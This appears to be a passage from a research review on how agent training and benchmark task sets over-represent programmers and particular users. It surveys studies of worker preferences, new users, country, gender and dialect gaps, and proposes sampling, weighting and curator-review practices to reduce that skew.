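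Workers' average rating of how much they wanted automation was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Their most common reason for wanting it was to free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks got a positive rating, and some workers there wanted help with administration but not with making the art. Workers' ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' ratings of what agents could do.

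To see what developers were building, Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks. They found that 41.0% of the matches fell on tasks that workers had little wish to automate. They call this a critical mismatch, but it is weak evidence of one. Workers gave about 54% of tasks an average rating of 3 or below, so roughly that share of matches would have fallen on those tasks if startups had ignored workers' wishes entirely. The number of startups per task also didn't differ significantly between tasks that workers wanted automated and tasks they didn't.

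The evidence of a focus on computing is stronger. The five occupations that matched the most startups were all in computing or business analysis. The three tasks with the most agent research papers, over 1,100 each, all belonged to computer scientists and programmers.

Shao and colleagues also compared workers' wishes for automation with use of Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of use. Ten occupations are about 1% of those in O\*NET, so ten average ones would have had a similar share. Comparing the 1.26% with the share of all workers in those ten occupations would show whether they used Claude less than other workers did.

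Workers in the survey also wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the tasks, and an equal partnership was the most commonly preferred arrangement in 47 of the 104 occupations. An agent gets no practice at such a partnership from a training task that gives it an instruction and then grades the final file, even if the task comes from the right occupation.

Many of the workers were stating wishes about agents they had never used. Shao and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn and two online work platforms, Prolific and Upwork, so they probably reached few people who are uncomfortable with computers. They also asked only about tasks already in O\*NET, so a worker could reject a listed task but had no direct way to add a missing one.

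### New users with real agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed the marketing of 102 agent products and sorted the advertised uses into three categories: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and research or advice. They then had 31 people attempt simple tasks from these categories with two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Participants planned a holiday, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development, thinking aloud as they worked.

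Most of the 31 participants succeeded reasonably well and liked the agents. They gave Manus an average usability score of 90.6 out of 100 for slides. But 14 participants ran into at least one operational error, and a grader that looked only at the results might have recorded few of these problems. Operator often froze without an error message, so some people blamed themselves or their computers.

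Shome and colleagues group the difficulties into five barriers. People didn't know what the agents could do, and the agents required trust they hadn't earned, didn't adapt to how people wanted to work, produced too much text to follow, and didn't detect when they were stuck. Operator repeatedly asked one participant to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. The participant thought this was a request to make the slides, and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Another participant asked for a talk about bats and got little more than photographs, which would have suited an expert but not someone who knew little about bats.

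Tasks with complete instructions and no user would reveal few of these problems. An agent can pass thousands of such tasks without having to explain a delay or find out how much someone already knows. The study therefore usefully supplements Wang and colleagues' audit, which would count the bat slides as covered work whether or not the person could present them.

Every participant was new to agents of this kind, so the study doesn't show that beginners get worse service than experts. Most already used chatbots often, and people with less experience might have had more trouble. The products have also changed since, and Operator is now part of ChatGPT.

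Anthropic (2026) found, in the March report of its Economic Index, that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and was about 4 points after it also accounted for factors such as country and choice of model. So the more experienced users' choice of tasks doesn't explain most of the gap.

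Experienced users may have learned how to phrase requests. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude within six months, leaving a more successful group. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, and it may favour the way experienced users write. None of this isolates the effect of training tasks, although tasks written by heavy users could well contribute to such a gap.

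### Countries, languages and other differences

Agents may get less use in poorer countries even if developers choose tasks fairly, because people there do different jobs. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two language models rate how much of each of 18,796 O\*NET tasks a current agent could take over. They weighted the ratings by the mix of jobs in each of 146 countries. Agents could at least partly take over tasks making up 48.7% of employment in high-income countries, 31.0% in middle-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones. The main reason is that more people in poorer countries do farm work, crafts and other manual jobs, which agents lack the bodies to do.

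Across 101 countries, this measure correlates at 0.86 with use of Claude per working-age adult. The jobs people do in each country could explain this, but both figures also rise with national income, which affects internet access and whether people can pay for a subscription. What agents can do in 2026 also depends partly on what developers trained them to do, so the ratings could already reflect developers' past choices. O\*NET describes American jobs and has few farming tasks, so it may have no task that matches what a farmer elsewhere wants help with, such as comparing crop prices or filling in a subsidy form.

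Anthropic and OpenAI report different trends in how use is spread across countries. In Anthropic's March report, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania as catching up. The products and periods differ, and OpenAI's evidence is partly about rankings, in which a country can rise while remaining far behind the leaders.

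The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) describes a noisy pattern in which programming dominates requests in countries where few people use Claude, and education and office work become more common as use spreads. A developer who sampled requests from a country with low adoption might therefore learn mostly about its programmers.

An occupational audit also can't detect gaps in language coverage. Neither of Wang and colleagues' trees records the language of an instruction, so a benchmark could cover every job family entirely in English. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active ChatGPT users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. This figure covers individual ChatGPT plans. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* explains that such figures exclude business accounts and OpenAI's agent Codex, so English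 may be more common among people who use agents at work.

Women and men in the same occupation also use Claude differently. In Anthropic's June survey, only 12% of the respondents whose answers could be linked to their usage were women. After adjustment for occupation, the share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the share in which the user handed over a task with little further input was 7.3 points lower. Women more often worked through a task in several rounds. A training set could therefore match users' occupations exactly and still favour the way men tend to use an agent.

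Income and education affect who uses these systems. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 51.8% of Korean workers use generative AI for work, but that use differs sharply by education and is much lower in service, sales and manual jobs. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses configuration files on GitHub to estimate how widely each occupation has adopted agents. Estimated adoption rises with wages, except in the most educated occupations, but it is more closely related to whether current tools can do the work. Few shop workers or carers use GitHub, so its files are poor evidence of how they might use an agent.

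Disability is missing from all these counts. Shome and colleagues describe their participants as "relatively young, able". A blind accountant may do the same job as a sighted colleague but need an agent to describe a chart or produce a spreadsheet that works with a screen reader. An audit could find many accounting tasks without showing whether any of them requires this. To check, it would have to record users' access needs as well as their occupations.

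### Whose writing passes a quality filter

Researchers have looked more closely at whose writing developers keep when they filter web pages for training than at whose work agent tasks cover. OpenAI filtered the text for GPT-3 with a classifier that favoured pages resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools, or from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its ratings didn't match other reasonable standards, such as whether a news source was factual.

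Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used a wider sample in *AboutMe*, drawing on the pages where millions of website owners describe themselves. They tested how ten filters affected pages by people with different interests, roles and locations. Some quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and some language filters failed to recognise English pages from certain parts of the world.

Of these audits, the high-school study is the most relevant to whose needs a curator's judgement favours. Choosing reference texts that seemed obviously good was enough to make the filter favour wealthy schools, even if its designers had no such preference. A model that filters agent tasks by comparing them with a curator's favourite examples could similarly disadvantage clerks' requests.

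Neither study tested whether filtering text led to some people being served worse than others, and text filters have since changed. In DataComp-LM, Wikipedia performed poorly as a reference for filtering, which gives developers a practical reason to drop some older assumptions about good writing. Any newer set of reference texts will also favour some writers over others.

### Better results on freelance work

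Agents have improved at other kinds of work despite uneven benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance projects in fields such as design, video and architecture. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

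This is a large gain in work that the older benchmarks mostly omit. Wang and colleagues' audit included only nine projects from the index. Such a rise would be very hard to explain if developers had trained agents only on programming tasks and that training had made them good only at programming.

But the score can't show which of those two things changed. Skills learned in programming may have transferred, for example because an agent can write code to edit a video or draw a floor plan. Developers may also have bought many more design and office tasks, or trained on projects much like those in the index. Starting reinforcement learning with a stronger model and allowing more computing time per attempt could have contributed too. Anthropic's result is for a finished model, which combines all of these.

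An average can also rise while service becomes less equal. Suppose half of the projects come from one group of clients and half from another, and the success rate rises from 4% to 62.6% for the first group and from 1% to 20% for the second. The average rises from 2.5% to 41.3%, but the gap between the groups grows from 3 to 42.6 percentage points.

Freelance clients aren't a random sample of users. They have a project they can hand to a stranger and a clear enough idea of the result to pay for it. Much of a clerk's daily work doesn't fit that description. To tell whether a model's gains come from skills transferring between types of work or from broader training, researchers would need scores on each type of project from several versions of the model, and each type's share of those versions' training data.

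## Sampling and review practices that reduce the skew

Developers can try to reduce skew in a task set at every stage, from deciding whom an agent should serve to publishing its test results. Researchers have tried some ways of doing this with agents, mostly when building test sets. Other methods come from survey research, and nobody seems to have tested them on agent tasks.

### Naming the target population

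A task set is skewed only relative to some population, so a developer has to name that population before anyone collects tasks. Naming it takes little time, and otherwise the tasks tend to come from whoever was easiest to reach.

OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is a well-documented example. It covers the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, its developers chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. They then recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write at least 30 tasks per occupation, drawn from their own work.

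This leaves much less to an engineer's intuition, but ranking occupations by total wages still favours people who earn more. It gives 100,000 managers on $150,000 the same importance as 300,000 clerks on $50,000. A developer who wanted to serve as many people as possible would rank occupations by number of workers instead. The recruits also needed a record of promotion and management responsibility, so they may have forgotten what a junior colleague finds confusing.

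At least three people reviewed every task. One worked in the task's occupation and judged whether the task was representative and whether a colleague could do it with the files provided. Tasks averaged 4.43 out of 5 for representativeness. But most reviewers came from the same pool of experts as the task writers, and they judged tasks one at a time. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 work activities but only 208 of 1,470 more specific occupational tasks.

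Some ordinary work was also unlikely to be included. An automated check flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as five minutes' work, although experts could overrule it. Half of the final tasks take a professional four hours or more. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. Experts rated only 8% of the tasks underspecified. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that an agent could take over a whole job.

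Starting from occupations therefore improved the spread across professions more than the spread within each one. It also took a lot of expert time, since an expert needed 109 minutes on average to grade a result.

### Building a list of requests

Once a developer has a target population, curators need a sampling frame that covers it. *Gym-Anything* (2026) builds one from economic data. It estimates each US occupation's share of output, uses a language model to find the software each occupation uses, and lists about 16,600 applications. It then selects 200 that can run in an isolated environment. Software that needs a paid licence or an employer's login often can't run in one, so the final selection may include an occupation but omit its main tool.

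Usage logs are closer to what people ask for. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) started with about 20,000 sessions from an online coding agent in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. A language model labelled each of these on six features, such as the type of task and the user's role. An algorithm then picked 300 requests one at a time, choosing whichever most reduced the remaining gaps between the sample and the traffic.

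They measured the remaining mismatch on each feature with the total variation distance,

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_v - q_v|,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of category $v$ in the traffic and $q_v$ is its share in the sample. A distance of 0.1 means that a tenth of the sample would have to change category to match. The 300 requests were within 0.03 of the traffic on every feature, while a combined set of 1,531 SWE-bench problems was between 0.23 and 0.79 away. Chance alone would not give such a close match. With 20 equally common categories, a random sample of 300 would typically be about 0.10 away.

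Gini and Galvani's districts also matched closely on the features they had chosen. The algorithm doesn't ensure a match on other features, such as how much a request leaves out, and 48% of the coding sessions had no label for type of task. The distances also apply to the 300 requests before screening. Shi and colleagues kept 129 of them, using rules that excluded trivial edits, simple lookups, and requests that needed private files or internal systems. They tried to preserve the mix, but the remaining requests would include little of the work of someone who mostly wants trivial edits.

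Logs also omit anyone who has never used the agent, and people whom it serves badly gradually drop out of them. Suppose 1,000 programmers and 1,000 clerks try an agent, and each sends ten requests a week. If 80% of the programmers and 30% of the clerks still use it a month later, clerks then send 3,000 of the 11,000 weekly requests, or 27%. A developer can recover some of the lost requests by sampling from each person's first week. Sampling people first, and then a few requests from each, also stops heavy users from dominating the sample.

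Privacy is a harder problem because people who paste a salary table into an agent are seldom thinking about training data, and removing names may not hide identities in a small office. Dropping every sensitive request protects privacy but removes most payroll, personnel and medical work from the training set. A developer could instead ask some users for permission, or keep a description of the request and build artificial files to go with it.

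Combining several sources of tasks should reduce the skew, because each has different gaps. Logs could supply requests from current users, workplace visits could reach people who have never tried an agent, and a list of occupational tasks could show what both had missed. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) draws its 200 test sessions from about four weeks of logs from a single game, a source that suits an agent built for that game but few others.

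Combining sources makes the chance of inclusion harder to calculate. If a clerk's request has a 2% chance of selection through the logs and a 5% chance through a workplace visit, its overall chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%. The developer therefore needs to know which requests could have come from either source, but people may not remember whether they have used the agent for the same job.

### Dividing 600 tasks among three groups

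Suppose the frame holds 6,000 requests from programmers, 3,000 from analysts and 1,000 from clerks, and the developer can afford 600 tasks. A draw in proportion to the groups' sizes would include only 60 of the clerks' requests. One compromise is to give each group 100 places and divide the other 300 in proportion, so that a group with $N_h$ requests gets

$$n_h = 100 + 300 \times \frac{N_h}{10{,}000}.$$

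A random draw within each group then fills the places.

| Group | Requests in the frame | Tasks drawn | Chance of inclusion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 6,000 | 280 | 4.7% | 21.4 |
| Analysts | 3,000 | 190 | 6.3% | 15.8 |
| Clerks | 1,000 | 130 | 13.0% | 7.7 |

With these weights, each clerk's task stands for 7.7 requests in the frame. To see what the compromise costs, suppose an agent's success rate is near 50% in every group:

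| Division of the 600 tasks | Programmers, analysts, clerks | Effective sample size for the overall average | Standard error for clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 360, 180, 60 | 600 | 6.5 points |
| 100 each, rest proportional | 280, 190, 130 | 545 | 4.4 points |
| Equal | 200, 200, 200 | 435 | 3.5 points |

The compromise reduces the standard error for clerks by about a third, but it reduces the precision of the overall average by as much as removing 55 tasks would. *Harness-Bench* (2026) uses a similar rule to choose which of 6,864 agent attempts people should annotate. Within each score band, it selects at least two attempts from each task type where available, then fills the remaining places in proportion to the number of attempts each type has left. It also records the inclusion probabilities, which are needed to calculate the weights later.

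Review and curation can still skew a stratified sample. If reviewers reject 30% of the clerks' tasks, the developer has to draw about 186 to end up with 130. Replacing rejected tasks at random restores the number of clerks' tasks, but the kinds that reviewers reject remain underrepresented. If a curator picks the "best" 130 instead of drawing them at random, the calculation above no longer applies.

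A training set doesn't have to reproduce the frame's mix, since its purpose is to improve the agent rather than to estimate an average. Suppose each doubling of the number of tasks from group $h$ adds $b_h$ points to the agent's success rate on that group's requests, and nothing transfers between groups. If $W_h$ is the group's share of the requests the developer wants to serve, average success is highest when

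$$n_h \propto W_h\,b_h.$$

The best division gives each group tasks in proportion to its relative size multiplied by its gain from practice. If practice helps every group equally, the shares are proportional to size, or 360, 180 and 60 tasks. If doubling the number of tasks adds six points for clerks, the smallest group, but only two for the others, the products are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6, and the best division is 300, 150 and 150. Such need-based shares suit a group that has had little practice so far. Equal shares make sense if the developer cares equally about each group's result, regardless of its size, and practice helps them all about equally.

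A low success rate alone doesn't show that a group needs more tasks. Clerks' requests may fail because the agent can't open their software, and then more practice won't help. Training small models on 50, 100 and 200 tasks from each group would give a rough estimate of $b_h$. No published agent experiment appears to compare the three kinds of share. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) did stratify the users in a training set, but they were simulated customers built from 43 profiles and four types of demand.

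*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares ways to choose test tasks. The researchers wanted a small subset of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, that would give agents nearly the same scores as all 295 of its tasks. For each of nine agents, they chose 32 tasks without using that agent's results, then compared the agent's score on those tasks with its score on the full set.

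| Way of choosing 32 tasks | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random | 5.95 points |
| Random within levels of difficulty | 5.08 points |
| Model-based | 8.08 points |
| Energy-based | 4.42 points |

The model-based method estimates each agent's ability from the selected tasks and uses it to predict the full score. The energy-based method describes each task by how the other agents scored on it, and looks for the subset $S$ that minimises

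$$2\,\overline{d}(S,\text{all}) - \overline{d}(S,S) - \overline{d}(\text{all},\text{all}),$$

where $\overline{d}$ is the average distance between the tasks' score patterns. The first term favours tasks that are close to the rest of the benchmark, and the second favours variety within the subset.

The energy-based method's large advantage with 50 tasks is probably partly luck. Its error on partial-credit scores is 2.16 points with 50 tasks, compared with 4.02 for stratified random sampling, which draws tasks at random within levels of difficulty. But the energy-based method's error is 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51. Stratified random sampling did nearly as well with 32 tasks and needs no search.

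Aggarwal and colleagues were trying to predict benchmark scores and did not test coverage of users. If the same agents pass a clerk's task and a programmer's task, the energy-based method treats the two as interchangeable and may drop either. A subset could predict OSWorld scores perfectly and still have every gap in OSWorld's coverage of users.

### Recording rejections and repairing tasks

A developer who deletes rejected tasks loses the data needed to calculate the share of each group's tasks that was kept. Developers could log each rejection with the task's source, the user's group, the curator, the reason, and whether anyone tried to repair the task. This might add a minute to each decision.

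Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, show the value of reporting how many tasks a filter removes. They began with all 2,058 core tasks that O\*NET lists for 123 occupations in business, management and computing. A language model judged which tasks an examiner could test remotely using only text, and 149 remained, or 7%. Readers therefore know how little of the work the test scores cover. This filter was unusually strict because the models being tested could not use tools.

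A second reviewer can estimate how many sound tasks each group lost by checking a random sample of the logged rejections. In the earlier example, the curator rejected 120 of 600 programmers' tasks and 280 of 400 clerks' tasks. Suppose the reviewer checks 50 rejections from each group and finds that 5 of the programmers' tasks and 25 of the clerks' tasks were sound. This suggests that the curator rejected about 12 sound tasks from programmers and 140 from clerks. If all the tasks the curator kept were sound, the curator kept about 98% of the programmers' sound tasks and 46% of the clerks'. The sample requires 100 extra reviews, compared with 400 for checking every rejection.

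The reasons curators give for rejecting tasks can hide the real cause, because "unrealistic" may mean only that the curator had never seen such a request. A second reviewer will repeat the error unless they know the work of the group the task comes from. A log of rejected tasks also can't include requests that nobody submitted.

Many rejected tasks need only a repair, although the engineers on SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent about two hours on each task. Shi and colleagues used agents to restore users' missing files from session records and invent plausible contents for the gaps. To check the result, they replayed the original session's commands and compared the output with the record. Agreement averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people accepted 82.6% of the reconstructed workspaces.

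Invented files may be tidier than the originals, but repairing the files and the grader first is still safer than rewriting the user's request.

### Assigning curators at random

If one curator reviews the office tasks and another reviews the programming tasks, nobody can tell whether different retention rates come from the curators or from the tasks. A developer can separate the two by sending each of the 600 tasks to a randomly chosen curator, and a fifth of them to a second curator as well, for 720 reviews in total.

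Having curators judge the same tasks makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose one curator keeps 80% of 60 clerical tasks and another keeps 60% of a different 60. The standard error of the 20-point difference is about 8 points. If both judge the same 60 tasks and disagree on only 18, it is about 6.6 points. Sixty shared tasks are enough to detect a large difference in taste but not a small one, so the developer should put more of the shared tasks in the groups that matter most.

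Labels can depend on the design of the review form as well as on the reviewer. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five ways of labelling the same 3,000 tweets. One version asked about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen. The others split the questions between screens or between two passes through the tweets, and varied their order. Across the five versions, the share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share marking offensive language from 51.6% to 59.0%.

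They then trained a separate model on the labels from each version, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. On a test set that combined all five kinds of label, the models' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on positive and negative cases, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. So changing the layout shifted the labels by about seven points and the models' accuracy by two or three. Agents learn very differently from BERT, and whether a file is missing is less a matter of opinion than whether a tweet is hateful. But whether a request is realistic is also a matter of opinion, and a team that asks this on the same screen as whether the task can be graded may get different answers than if it asked the two questions separately.

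Neither random assignment nor overlap can reveal a blind spot that every curator shares, such as the experts' habit in WorkWorlds of picking very few files. Some curators should therefore come from the groups the agent is meant to serve.

### Interviewing users about a task

Cognitive interviews could check how these groups understand a task. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on agent tasks, so the following is a proposal. The interviewer shows a user the request and its files, but not the reference solution or the grading criteria, and asks:

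1. What is this person asking for, in your own words?
2. What would you need to know before you started?
3. What are two different results you would accept, and one you would send back?
4. When did you last need something like this, what did you ask for, and which files did you have?

A clerk shown the request "can you do the regional numbers for March?" might say that "regional" means the company's sales territories, that nothing is missing because everyone uses the same workbook, and that either a table or a short email would do. The clerk might also remember that last time the workbook had two sheets for March, and the later one was correct. A curator could then leave the request as it is, add the second sheet, and make the grader accept both formats.

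The last question also gives curators new tasks, which interviews about a finished survey rarely do. The interviewer could ask that question first in half of the interviews to keep the written task from influencing people's memories. Watching people work would also help. Before interviews for *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a questionnaire about chance discoveries online, researchers watched each person use a familiar platform, which made the reasoning behind the answers easier to follow.

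The same researchers use a distinction from the survey methodologist Gordon Willis. A descriptive interview records how people understand an item, while a reparative one is also used to bring their understanding closer to what the author meant. Questionnaire designers often want reparative interviews, but an agent has to follow the user's meaning. A curator who keeps rewriting a request until users read it as the curator does may end up with a request that no user would write.

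*Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes how researchers used think-aloud interviews at Google to test survey questions about AI tools. They interviewed nine of the company's software engineers, and then eight on a second set of questions. The study did not use the interviews to test tasks for an agent.

Showing each of the clerks' 130 tasks to three people takes about 98 hours if each hour-long interview covers four tasks. A developer could instead interview people about a random third of the tasks and look for recurring problems. Three people will often miss a problem that affects one user in ten. People also tend to remember unusual occasions better than typical ones.

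A fair test of expert review against interviews would randomly assign half the tasks to each method and allow the same time for repairs. New users from the same occupation would then judge agents' results on both halves. The better method would be the one whose graders agreed more often with those users.

### Weighting and reporting results by group

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the programmers' tasks, 70% of the analysts' and 50% of the clerks'. The unweighted average over the 600 tasks is 70.3%. Weighting by the allocation table gives 74%, which estimates success on the whole frame. If the target population is 40% programmers, 30% analysts and 30% clerks, the average is 68%. Each average is correct for a different population, but only the separate results for each occupation show that clerks fare worst.

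*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the user matters when the task stays the same. A language model rewrote the requests for 74 computer tasks, each in the voice of four kinds of user: a domain expert, an older adult, a young adult, and a practical user with a deadline. The model also answered the agent's questions in character and rated the result. Nine agents attempted every version.

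| Who asked | Average task completion | Average satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark request | 68.9% | 4.04 |
| Expert | 50.4% | 3.59 |
| Practical user | 44.5% | 3.33 |
| Young adult | 41.4% | 3.42 |
| Older adult | 40.2% | 3.10 |

Each agent had a gap of 10 to 13 points between its best-served and worst-served groups. The ranking of agents also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the best on the original requests but seventh of nine on the older adults' requests.

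In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the agent was not at fault, because the user had asked it to stop, for example before sending an offer, and the grader counted this as a failure. In 59.9%, the agent tried to do what the user had asked for and got it wrong. With GPT-6 Astra, neither showing the agent the user's profile nor requiring it to ask a question was enough to recover the loss.

These users were simulated, so the results may partly reflect how the model imitates older people's writing. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on customer-service tasks such as changing an order. The agent was always GPT-4o, but changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

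The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom tried four of 18 tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate is based on only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

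Simulated users were also a worse guide to some groups than to others. Seshadri and colleagues compared success rates with real and simulated users at six levels of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of each gap is probably an artefact of how the tasks were sorted, which was by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five attempts 33% of the time. Some "impossible" tasks had therefore failed by chance, and real users would have done better on them even if the simulation were perfect. This doesn't explain why the gap differed between dialects, since everyone drew from the same 18 tasks.

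The simulated users were more polite than the real users and asked more questions. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers blamed the user in 62% of those with real users and 40% of those with simulated users. Developers can use simulated users to try many phrasings cheaply and find faults before a release, but they need real people to measure how well an agent serves a particular group.

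Reporting results by group requires enough tasks in each group. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, so a result for one occupation could easily be off by 20 points if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Developers also have to decide which groups to report, and a table of occupations would not have shown the difference between dialects.

### Which practices have the best evidence?

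Repairing unfair graders has the strongest support of the practices researchers have tested on agents, because it is the only one backed by a training experiment, Zhang and colleagues' audit of coding tasks. Reporting by group comes next. The study of dialects used real people and found a large gap, though measuring a gap doesn't close it. The evidence for stratified draws is weaker, since in *cua-speedrun* they reduced the error in predicting a benchmark score by less than a point. Trace2Eval and GDPval show that developers can match a task set to real traffic or start from a list of occupations, but neither tested whether an agent trained on such tasks serves people more equally.

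Random sampling with known chances of inclusion, along with weighting based on those chances, has by far the best support of the practices borrowed from surveys. That support comes from both mathematics and comparisons such as the Dutch election polls. Randomly assigning reviewers is also a standard way to separate the reviewers' effects from those of the material, and *Annotation Sensitivity* shows that it works with data for training a model. The evidence for cognitive interviews is mixed even for survey questions. There is little direct experimental evidence for combining several sampling frames or for logging rejections.

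Teams have reason to start with the practices that take the least work, even if others have stronger evidence behind them. Naming the population, drawing tasks at random within groups, logging rejections and reporting results by group would add perhaps a few days' work to a set of 600 tasks. Repairing 100 of those tasks at two hours each would take one person five weeks. A small team could apply the first four practices to the whole set, then use the log to decide which groups' tasks to repair first.
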